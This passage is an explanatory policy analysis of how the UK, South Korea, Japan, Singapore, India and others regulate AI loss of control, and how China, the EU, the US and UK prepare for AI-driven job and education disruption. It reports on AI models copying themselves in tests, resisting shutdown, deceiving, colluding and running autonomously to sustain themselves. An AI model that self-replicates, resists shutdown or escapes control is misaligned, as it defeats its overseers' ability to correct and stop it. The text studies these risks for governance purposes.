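The first gap the committee lists, the lack of a definition of acceptable harm and risk, affects most of the others. A minister who had the power to stop a model but no threshold for using it would have to decide each case under pressure, and a company could reasonably call the decision arbitrary. The committee holds that such decisions belong to a government accountable to Parliament, not to developers or AISI's scientists. This departs from the EU code, under which companies set their own risk tiers. The principle is right but hard to apply, because, as the MPs accept, AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks.

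Access and incident reporting do not depend on that definition, so Parliament could legislate for them first. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) already lists possible questions for the companies in September, including whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, "unauthorised replication" and evidence that human control may be failing. For a drafter worried about self-replication, this is a better starting list than California's because companies would have to report these events even if nobody was hurt.

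The committee also thinks Britain may need several kinds of law at once, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. British employers already have a similar duty to keep people safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors can halt dangerous work before an accident. With a general duty, Parliament need not predict every way a model could cause harm. But unless inspectors could also halt dangerous AI work, courts would mostly apply the duty after harm had occurred. The committee's proposal to criminalise the misuse of models would do little about loss of control, because typically no one intends it.

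Governments normally reply to a committee within two months, which would mean mid-January 2027. The October announcements overlap with some of what the MPs want, particularly on near-miss reporting and verifying developers' claims, but do not include a power to halt a model or a definition of acceptable risk.

### Burnham's warning

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). He relied on a letter from AISI's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

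The letter is more cautious than the headlines. In the passage Burnham read out, the directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It would be wrong to quote this lack of evidence as a finding that the techniques will fail.

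Much of the concern is about recursive self-improvement, which the directors thought had "come a lot closer in recent months". ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog, summarises the evidence in the letter. Anthropic reported that AI models now lead 26 percent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported that its average researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work for each day they work themselves. These are the companies' own measures, and "leading" research is a vague term. A clearer figure is that about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. If each took one action a minute, human reviewers would have 1.8 million actions an hour to check.

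Burnham asked other countries to "draw a line in the sand" and accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester compact" at the November summit. His principles include human control, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI. He conceded that the world could not wait a year for the summit, and he had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

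President Trump is an obstacle to the compact. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and a text that the United States would sign might include very little on verification. Burnham is also asking other governments for something British law does not yet require. Other leaders may point out that a country with few frontier developers gives up little by proposing strict rules for them. Legislating at home first would be a good answer, especially since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

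### How much goodwill can carry

The strongest argument for the British model is that it can adapt quickly. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 newer models had cut the doubling time to under five months. Over two years, a fairly normal time for a complicated law to take effect, task length would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 28-fold if it doubled every five months. AISI can rewrite its tests for each new model without consulting anybody, while a regulator whose tests were fixed in legislation would soon be measuring the wrong thing.

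AISI also has the staff to do the work. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million a year. Its technical team is larger than the European Commission's evaluation unit, which has only 36 people, but Britain has none of the Commission's strong legal powers over frontier developers.

Supporters of the voluntary model worry that legal powers would damage AISI's relationship with companies. A company may be willing to show an unfinished model to researchers who cannot punish it, but be more guarded with a regulator. This concern is serious, but aviation has a way to address it. British air accident investigators have a legal right to evidence and do not assign blame, while a separate regulator can ground aircraft. Parliament could likewise give AISI a right of access and leave the power to halt a model with another body. Companies would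 probably still be somewhat less candid, because they would know that a bad result might reach the regulator.

Friendly relations with companies also have drawbacks. In the same September letter, Onwurah objected to plans for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to remain chair of the public research funder ARIA while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic, which she called a "clear conflict of interest". ARIA is separate from AISI, but Britain has few AI experts, and a government that relies on companies' goodwill will find it harder to stay independent of them.

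Goodwill is also least dependable when a test finds a problem, which is when it matters most. A company has little to lose from letting AISI test a model if the result is good. But if the result is bad, a company facing a three-month fix and a rival's imminent release of a better model has a strong reason to decide that AISI's test was unrealistic, and it could do so without breaking any law.

A government that wants to copy the UK's approach before it has a law can at least put the terms in a written agreement. The agreement should specify which version of a model the institute will see, how many weeks it will have, and whether it may publish without the company's consent. It should also commit the company to explain its decision publicly if it releases a model against the institute's advice. Smaller countries may struggle to get even this, because companies cooperate with AISI partly for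 its testers' skill, and a new institute with ten staff has much less to offer.

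## Choices made in South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India

American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest AI models, so other governments have to manage models trained abroad. As of July 2026, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India had no rule that named loss of control as a risk developers must assess before releasing a model. Schwab and colleagues found only five such provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, all of them from the EU. South Korea comes closest, with a general safety duty in binding law. The other three governments rely mainly on guidance, research and their power as customers.

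### South Korea: a binding duty with no named risk

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). That claim holds only for individual countries, because the EU's duties had already applied for more than five months.

The main safety duty in South Korea's AI Basic Act is in Article 32. Operators of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds that operators must submit the results, and that the rules also apply to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic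 Act* advises American companies to check their compliance before they launch a product in Korea.

Schwab and colleagues found that the act names no catastrophic risk and refers instead to matters such as critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. A developer could therefore submit a careful assessment of discrimination and power cuts that never mentions whether people can shut the model down. The science ministry could argue that "risks" includes loss of control, but it would have no clause to cite. Signatories of the EU's code, by contrast, must always assess loss of control.

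Few models are likely to fall under Article 32. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. A system must also be state of the art and meet a test for how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but creates no Article 32 duties in Korea. As with the EU's definition, a dangerous model could also fall outside Article 32 once newer models overtake it.

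The threshold is especially unsuitable for self-replication. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that copied itself in Palisade Research's tests, has about 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text. A model of this size would therefore reach 10²⁶ operations only after training on more than 600 trillion tokens, when tens of trillions are usual. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds blunt and criticizes the act for burdening companies with process-heavy reporting instead of judging performance. ITIF worries mostly about rules that cover too much, but this threshold covers too little to address self-replication.

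The act's clearest requirement on human control applies to a separate category, "high-impact" AI, which is defined by field of use. Operators of high-impact systems need a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The fields include student assessment, as the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* shows. Software that marks schoolwork therefore counts as high-impact, but a general coding agent with access to thousands of servers might not. A system can belong to both categories, as Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, and would then have to meet both sets of rules.

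Schwab and colleagues found that South Korea's AI safety institute, like Britain's, has no enforcement powers. The ministry could close the largest gap without a new act by listing loss of control and unauthorised replication in its safety notice among the risks that operators must assess.

### Japan: guidance that companies may treat as an order

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 works through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The Act probably contains no provision on loss of control, since Schwab and colleagues counted any document that had one, and their list for Japan includes no binding instrument.

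In Japan, however, legal form may be a poor guide to whether companies comply. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security, which the government issued without naming its target. This is one anonymous interview, and the example involves companies that regularly deal with Japanese ministries. A developer in California has less reason to worry about a ministry's displeasure, unless it wants to sell to the Japanese government.

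Japan's 2026 guideline on buying and using generative AI requires suppliers to satisfy check sheets covering conformity and testing. Agencies verify a system before putting it into service and again after a major update to the model. The second check is valuable for control risks because an update can give an agent abilities that nobody tested when the government signed the contract. Officials could add a question about shutdown to a check sheet much faster than parliament could pass a law. However, companies that don't sell to the government can ignore the guideline.

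### Singapore: naming the risk in a research agenda

Singapore has published more on how to test AI than almost any other government its size, but has made very little of it compulsory. Its AI Verify toolkit names specific technical attacks to test for. A 2024 framework for generative AI proposes a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, a way to accredit testers. In January 2026 the government added a framework for AI agents, which is also voluntary. Schwab and colleagues found only one firm commitment in Singapore's testing documents: the government's own promise, in its 2023 strategy, to test frontier models.

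Loss of control and replication appear by name in a different kind of document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026). It came out of a meeting in May 2026, when Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries to agree on priorities for safety research. It describes loss of control, both active and passive, as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

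The document treats autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown as precursor capabilities, which researchers can measure before any real loss of control. It describes the existing test results as early evidence about separate abilities and says current systems still cannot cause a full loss of control. It calls for clear red lines for these abilities, and for infrastructure that would alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of a model crosses a regulatory threshold.

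None of this creates a duty. Casper and Mindermann describe the text as "not a policy document", and contributors took part as individuals. Unusually, the contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as from the Korean and Japanese safety institutes and India's technology ministry. An official in any of these countries who wants a national rule to cover replication can cite wording that colleagues and developers have already discussed. But the organisers chose whom to invite, so the text does not measure opinion among AI researchers in general.

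A companion report on AI agents is closer to something a regulator could use. Its ten principles include giving an agent only the access it needs, making its identity traceable and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

### India: human control "as far as possible"

India's government decided against a general AI law. A committee appointed by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) concluded in the ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" on the current assessment of risks. The committee preferred to have existing regulators govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution if all else is equal.

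The summary of risks in the Guidelines covers malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and national security. It omits loss of control, but other parts of the document address it. Under the "People First" principle, humans "should, as far as possible, have final control over AI systems". Schwab and colleagues also found a provision that people must approve critical actions before an AI system takes them, and another on testing whether people can control a system. Only one other jurisdiction in their sample had any provision on such tests. On paper, India's voluntary guidance therefore addresses loss of control more directly than South Korea's binding law does.

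The phrase "as far as possible" weakens the principle. A company whose agents make thousands of decisions an hour could say that human approval was not possible. The rule on critical actions is better, if somebody defines "critical". To address replication, the definition should include starting new copies of a model, renting computers and changing the agent's own permissions.

MeitY's committee also wants a national risk assessment framework based on "empirical evidence of harm". That is sensible for discrimination or fraud, which leave victims and records, but for loss of control it means waiting until the harm has happened. The committee could still change this approach, since its long-term plans include new laws based on emerging risks and capabilities, and it expects some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures.

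The Guidelines acknowledge that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies. The committee proposed a high-level AI Governance Group, an expert committee to advise it, and a safety institute to supply technical knowledge. Sector regulators keep the power to enforce the law (Press Information Bureau, 2025), so the central bank could deal with a bank's agent that moved money without approval. It is much less clear which regulator would step in if the same agent copied itself to a rented server and was no longer working for a bank or hospital.

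### What the two comparative studies measured

Schwab and colleagues chose their twenty jurisdictions to cover different regions, levels of influence and languages the team could read. They searched official sources up to 30 July 2026 and split each document into provisions, recording who had to do what and whether the duty was binding. They collected 101 documents containing 382 provisions. They also recorded 205 "confirmed absences", where a completed search found nothing.

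A document qualified for inclusion if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed a risk specific to general-purpose AI. A provision on loss of control, or on AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, automatically met the second criterion because the researchers considered both risks inherent in advanced general-purpose systems. Other risks had to meet further conditions. The researchers defined loss of control broadly enough to include any system that people cannot reliably correct or interrupt, and any system that recursively improves itself.

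Many of the 101 documents qualified because they define generative AI or deal with deepfakes, so the total is not a count of documents about loss of control. Among provisions on assessing large-scale risks, 11 name loss of control, compared with 21 that name cyber risks and 21 that name fundamental rights.

The table gives the study's counts for the four countries. The last column draws on the documents described above.

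| Country | Documents counted | Of which binding | Provisions | Closest approach to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | 2 | 16 | General duty to assess and reduce risks, above 10²⁶ operations |
| Japan | 5 | 0 | 25 | Checks on AI that the government buys |
| Singapore | 13 | 3 | 27 | Named in a research agenda, with no duty |
| India | 9 | 1 | 20 | Voluntary rule that people approve critical actions |

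South Korea has the fewest provisions but the strongest law, so the number of provisions is a poor measure of strength. The count has one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline scores higher than a short statute.

The study is also limited to what documents require and does not assess whether anyone complies. It excludes defence and national security, where some governments may keep their strictest rules on AI. Its categories come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU appears the most complete. AI models assisted with 471 of the 587 records, though a researcher checked each one against the source.

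Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. In their detailed findings, however, they count Article 30 of South Korea's act as a binding evaluation mechanism that reaches developers, so South Korea may be an exception.

Prabhakar and colleagues compare eight governments as of 15 August 2026, the four in this section plus China, the EU, the UK and the United States. They assess each government's whole portfolio of laws, strategies, institutions and guidance rather than counting provisions. They score each criterion against described levels and link every score to the passage that supports it. The criteria cover serious AI risks, the stages of a system's life, protections for affected people, and whether the responsible institutions can carry out the commitments in the documents. Having a large economy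 or many chips does not raise a government's score.

Judging a government's whole portfolio avoids comparing South Korea's act with Japan's while overlooking Japan's purchasing rules. However, a government can do well overall because of its rules on privacy and discrimination, so the result for serious risks and the passages behind it are a better guide to its treatment of loss of control than any total. Prabhakar and colleagues also chose their sample for variety, so it cannot show what is typical, and they too assess documents rather than outcomes.

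### Whether to leave frontier developers to other governments

Schwab and colleagues discuss the writer Anton Leicht, who argues that countries like these never had much influence over frontier developers abroad and that trying to constrain those developers is now counterproductive. He thinks they should instead govern how people use AI within their borders. His argument is partly convincing for loss of control, because a new model is most likely to escape during training or testing, and an official in Delhi or Tokyo cannot inspect a test environment in San Francisco.

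But an escaped copy could run on a server in Singapore, and open-weight models are already on computers in every country. Casper and Mindermann also cite projects such as Conway and Moltbook as evidence that existing agents can pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They report fears that some systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". If people start releasing such agents on purpose, lacking a frontier developer will not protect a country.

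Governments that host data centres can therefore act without reaching the developer. They could require cloud providers to verify who rents powerful computers, and to shut down a program when no person or company takes responsibility for it. Such a rule would not affect copies on hacked machines, but it would block the easier route of renting computers.

### Borrowing rules, tests and bargaining power

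Most governments that borrow from the EU's AI Act have taken the part less relevant to loss of control. The act has one set of rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside South Korea, other governments adopted the first classification, but none adopted the second by name. A copy of the high-risk rules would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not the same model escaping from its developer.

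A government can also do nothing and let EU rules protect its citizens indirectly, as Switzerland does to some extent. Whether this works is disputed. Skeptics argue that companies will sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork. Others reply that the EU code's safety measures change the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much. This reply is fairly persuasive for safeguards built into a model through training. However, the Swiss government does not receive the developer's report on the model, which goes to EU authorities.

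Pooling tests appeals to countries that cannot afford a large institute, and several of them already belong to an international network of AI evaluation bodies. Casper and Mindermann describe a technical arrangement that would make sharing easier. Testers would never get direct access to a model's weights, which protects the developer's property. The developer would never learn exactly which tests they ran, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

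The drawback of joint testing is that the best-resourced partner tends to choose the subjects and methods. A smaller institute can gain influence by offering something the others lack. Safety tests in Korean, Japanese or Hindi are a good candidate, because Casper and Mindermann list multilingual tests among the gaps in current research. A joint test has no legal effect by itself. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

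Buying conditions have more force because a supplier that refuses them loses the contract. The best example for loss of control is in the Australian state of New South Wales. State agencies there must use a 2026 assessment framework that covers resistance to shutdown, deception, collusion, self-preservation, limits on self-replication, and switches that stop a system in real time. A purchasing officer can question a supplier on each of these points, and a false answer could be a breach of contract. A single state is a small customer for a frontier developer, so governments would do better to agree on the same questions. They would still have no seller to question when an agency downloads an open-weight model for free.

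Existing regulators can apply similar pressure. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance on AI may put its licence at risk, even if the guidance is formally voluntary. Of the 55 provisions that Schwab and colleagues classed as enforceable guidance, 15 came from four financial documents. But a supervisor usually writes rules for the harms it was set up to prevent. An agent could copy itself to an outside server without causing a data breach, an interruption of service or a suspicious payment, so existing reporting duties might not apply.

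Paying for research is the easiest option politically because it imposes nothing on anyone. It can produce better tests and domestic experts, but it cannot make companies adopt the results. Casper and Mindermann note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability alongside research.

Conditions on government purchases are probably the best place to start for a country with little money and no frontier developer. They need no new law, they apply to foreign companies, and officials can revise them with each contract. For a country with many data centres, rules on cloud computing would come next.

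### A named risk with no body responsible for it

Whichever option a government chooses, the most common failure is to mention the risk in a strategy or set of principles and do nothing more. The United Arab Emirates is an extreme example. Nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions related to loss of control in Schwab and colleagues' data come from Emirati documents, but many of these prohibitions are ethical principles, such as that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The country did not require serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI to be reported.

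Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 56 percent do not specify who would notice a breach. The rest most often rely on the regulated company to monitor itself. No jurisdiction had assigned its AI safety institute to watch for breaches, although the institutes' staff may be best able to recognise them.

Governments can have reasons to name a risk before making an agency responsible for it. An early mention can justify a budget, and ministries may need time to settle which of them has authority over the risk. Leaving the question open for years is harder to defend, because an agency has no reason to hire experts or rehearse a response until it is put in charge.

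Governments can often repair the omission by adding to their existing rules. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law, prohibited some commercial uses of AI in 2023 unless they met certain conditions. In 2026 it added accredited bodies to certify that systems meet those conditions. India could similarly add to its rule on critical actions. It could require companies to tell the national computer emergency response team when an agent takes such an action without approval, and name one ministry to decide whether the agent may keep running.

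## Preparing for disruption of work and education

China lists job losses and weaker learning as AI safety risks in the same document that covers loss of control. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom mostly leave these problems to labour policy, schools and product rules. The difference is smaller in practice, because China's employment measures also come from outside its safety framework.

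### What the Chinese frameworks warn about

In version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (2024), TC260 put work and education under "challenging traditional social order". It warned that AI was transforming "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". The warning is about attitudes, and the same sentence refers to job losses only indirectly, by mentioning the reconstruction of traditional industries.

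Version 2.0 (2025) was much more direct. Sheehan and Singer quote its prediction of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" as labour becomes less valuable in production. TC260 also worried that reliance on AI tools could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity".

According to SESEC, the same version introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. These levels are poorly suited to job losses because TC260 grades each system separately, and unemployment can come from thousands of companies adopting different systems, none of which would get a high grade. For example, if every firm buys a low-risk payroll assistant from a different supplier, most payroll clerks may lose their jobs without any of the assistants moving up a level.

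In version 3.0 (2026), TC260 introduces derivative risks by describing AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, then adds that AI might even escape human control. It therefore presents social disruption as more certain than loss of control. Its technical countermeasures for all these risks fill only about a page of the Chinese text. This is understandable because a cybersecurity committee can advise developers on technical measures, such as an off switch, but has no power to fund social programs such as unemployment benefits.

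### China's employment measures

China's cabinet, the State Council, was already working on employment when version 2.0 appeared. In August 2025 it issued a document calling for faster adoption of AI in nearly every industry (State Council, 2025). According to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, the document also asked for more AI training and better assessment of employment risks. The labour ministry promised a dedicated policy in January 2026.

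The State Council's five-year employment plan followed in June. *China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026) lists the plan's aims for 2026–2030, which include stable employment, fairer access to jobs and better matching of people to posts. *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* (Huang) adds that the plan prioritises stabilising employment in labour-intensive industries. The plan treats avoiding large-scale unemployment as a bottom line. Most of its goals are qualitative, such as keeping unemployment "effectively controlled", but the goal of getting at least one member of every jobless household into work is easier to check.

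The most detailed measures are in guidelines that the State Council's General Office (2026) signed on 16 October and published a week later. They contain 18 tasks, several of which deal directly with displacement:

- Officials should promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and be cautious about its pace in labour-intensive industries.
- When they review AI projects that need market approval and could hit employment hard, they should assess the risk to jobs at the same time.
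- Companies that introduce AI on a large scale are encouraged to try an "unemployment buffer period", which means warning affected workers in advance and helping them move to other work.
- Departments should share data, run a special survey of jobs that AI creates and replaces, and prepare contingency plans for large-scale unemployment.

Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, describe this as a shift from responding to layoffs towards limiting them beforehand. The risk assessment is the most original part, but the General Office does not define what counts as a large effect on employment, and local officials who want an AI industry have a reason not to find one. If an assessment does find a large effect, the project can still go ahead, and departments only have to coordinate support for the people affected.

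The buffer period is weaker still, because the General Office sets no minimum length and a company that ignores it breaks no rule in the guidelines. Courts may offer firmer protection. Caixin reported in April 2026 that Chinese courts had ruled that companies could not fire workers simply to replace them with AI. But these rulings cover only dismissals, so they don't help graduates whom companies never hire.

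The General Office wants eligible unemployed people who paid into the insurance scheme to receive their benefits in full and on time. Many gig workers fall outside the main schemes, so it also encourages them to join the employees' pension system and promises to expand a pilot on workplace injuries. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai argues that China should also reform household registration, the system that ties many public services to a person's place of origin. Without that reform, a migrant worker who loses a factory job may be unable to use the support available in the city.

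The education measures mainly aim to produce skilled workers. Universities and vocational schools are to add AI courses, and AI education is to reach every stage of schooling. The General Office also wants students to develop exploratory and creative thinking, which comes closest to addressing TC260's warning about independent learning. However, it proposes no way to check whether students are losing the ability to learn independently.

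The guidelines put the labour and economic planning departments in charge but set no budget or numerical target. Huanqiu's *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* reports that the government did set a target of subsidising more than 10 million training places in 2026, though these were not specifically for people affected by AI.

### The EU regulates the tools, not the number of jobs

The EU's AI Act classifies some AI systems used in work and education as high-risk. These include workplace systems that screen applicants, influence promotion or dismissal, or monitor performance, and systems used in education to decide admissions, assess learning or detect cheating. Providers must manage the risks and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act also bans most systems that infer emotions in workplaces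 and schools.

These rules protect people from unfair or intrusive decisions, but they do not address job losses. An employer could use a carefully tested, well-supervised hiring system and still dismiss most of its recruiters.

Employment is not one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's code of practice must always assess. The closest is "economic security", one of several examples they should draw on when looking for other systemic risks. A developer could reasonably consider mass unemployment under that heading, but would struggle to do much about it because thousands of customers decide whether to use the model to help staff or replace them.

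The EU has a separate fund for workers who have already lost their jobs, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers. It can pay part of the cost of retraining and job-search help after a major restructuring, normally one with at least 200 redundancies, and automation is among the causes it covers. Unlike China's buffer period, the fund has a clear trigger and a source of money. Like the Chinese court rulings, however, it does not apply when a company stops recruiting, because nobody is made redundant.

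### Monitoring and retraining in the United States and the United Kingdom

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers workers in its chapter on innovation. It proposes that statistical agencies use their existing data to study AI's effect on the labour market, and that the Labor Department set up a research hub to analyse the results. The department would also spend an unspecified amount of discretionary funds on rapid retraining for people whose jobs AI displaces. The plan's premise is that AI will complement workers instead of replacing them, so if the research hub found that AI was replacing them, this would count against the whole policy.

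American statisticians would have an easier job if companies had to report why they cut jobs. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Companies could still tell investors that a layoff was due to AI and tell the government that it was due to weak demand.

Wang Yan and Wu Yijun (2026), researchers at Boston University, point out in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* that the White House Accord of September 2026 does not cover jobs or the distribution of income. They want AI governance to include both technical safety and workers' interests.

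The British government set up a unit on AI and the future of work in January 2026, and aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. That target is easy to meet with short courses, and meeting it would show little about whether the people trained keep or find jobs. In education, Britain has done more than most countries to turn general concerns into standards that suppliers can act on. The Department for Education's safety standards for generative AI in schools cover pupils' cognitive development as well as harmful content, so a school can ask whether a product encourages pupils to work out an answer before showing it to them.

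### Two Asian programmes with firm commitments

Singapore gives its citizens money to retrain without making them prove that AI took their job. Since 2024, those aged 40 and over have received S$4,000 in training credit, and people who take longer full-time courses can receive an allowance of up to S$3,000 a month. But the program also pays for some people who would have trained anyway, and it offers little to a 23-year-old looking for a first job, who is too young for the credit.

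Firm targets can also fail, as South Korea found when it set dates for introducing AI textbooks before it had good evidence that they helped pupils learn. The government introduced the textbooks in mathematics, English and computing in March 2025 and planned to extend them to more subjects by 2028. In August 2025 the National Assembly removed their status as official textbooks, so schools could treat them as optional material.

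### What the American jobs figures can show

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

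The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the gap of 1.5 million also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. If employment was exactly on trend in April 2023, about 800,000 of the missing jobs are expected growth that did not happen, and a flatter trend line would eliminate many of them.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely sole cause. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and could do little office work without supervision. Interest rates had risen sharply over the previous year, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may well explain more of the gap in 2026 than it did at the start, but a comparison with a trend cannot separate the causes.

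If AI were already replacing office workers on a large scale, companies should be producing more with fewer people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had grown 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. This counts against very large effects so far, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones, because office work is only part of the economy and companies may stop hiring before the savings they expect have arrived.

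International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employee pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI investment may have contributed by raising profits, but so may many other things. The fall matters for preparation whatever caused it. Wang and Wu observe that pension systems funded from wages come under strain when profits grow faster than wages. Unemployment insurance would face the same strain and could run short of money when more people needed it.

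Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Press coverage blames AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but the figures do not include students' reasons. They do show that education ministries may have to respond to people's expectations of AI well before economists agree on its effects.

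A better study would compare hiring in occupations where AI can do most of the work with hiring in similar occupations where it cannot, within the same industries and among workers of the same age. If hiring fell much more in the first group after capable tools arrived, high interest rates would be a poor explanation. Governments need payroll and vacancy records for this comparison, and data on which employers use AI and for what. China's planned survey would collect some of this information.

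Chinese official sources currently offer weaker indicators. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that AI-related job postings on one recruitment platform rose by 789 percent in a year. A rise that large usually means the starting number was small. The figure also counts only the jobs that AI creates, so a ministry that relied on it alone would miss even severe displacement.

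### Why trials of AI tutors disagree

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had conflicting results. Random assignment gives them an advantage over the employment figures because, apart from access to the tutor, the groups should differ only by chance.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. If scores are normally distributed, that would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates. Because Google DeepMind was reporting on its own product, an independent replication would be useful.

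*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who used the Khan Academy learning platform with access to an AI tutor made small gains, similar to those of pupils who used it without one. Those with access seldom used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering a tutor than about the effect of learning with one.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026), a study covering 30 instructors at a US university, found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. A drop of that size would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. One plausible explanation is that students let the tutor do work they would have learned from, but the grades alone cannot confirm this.

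The results are compatible because the conditions differed. In Sierra Leone teachers led the sessions, in Tennessee pupils mostly ignored the tutor, and the university students were older and doing a different kind of work. "AI tutoring" is too broad a category for a government to approve or ban on this evidence. A ministry could defend paying for teacher-led use with regular tests of what pupils can do, but it would find it much harder to defend buying licences for every school and leaving pupils to use the tutor on their own.

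The trials also do little to resolve TC260's worry about independent learning, because eight weeks is too short to show whether pupils come to depend on a tutor. To test that, researchers would have to take the tutor away after a year or two and see how well pupils learn something new without it.

### One framework or two

The best argument for considering social and control risks together is that people can lose the skills they need to take over from an AI system. Wang and Wu want people in critical jobs to keep training by hand and practising for emergencies, and they say that clicking "confirm" on a screen is not real review. Suppose an electricity company lets AI agents run its control room and stops recruiting junior engineers. Ten years later the experienced engineers retire, and nobody can run the grid without the agents. A labour ministry would see a few hundred lost jobs, and a safety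 regulator would see a working off switch. Only someone looking at both would notice that the company could no longer safely use the switch.

A survey of how much work companies have handed to AI agents would help measure job displacement and would also show where people depend on AI systems too much to turn them off.

Unemployment and loss of control otherwise need mostly different treatment. Unemployment is measurable and usually builds up over months or years, so a government can watch an indicator and spend more when it gets worse. Waiting for an indicator to worsen would be too late for an irreversible loss of control. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that Cai wants institutions ready before the impact on jobs is felt, even though its size is highly uncertain. That is sensible, but preparing an insurance scheme is a different kind of precaution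 from withholding a model.

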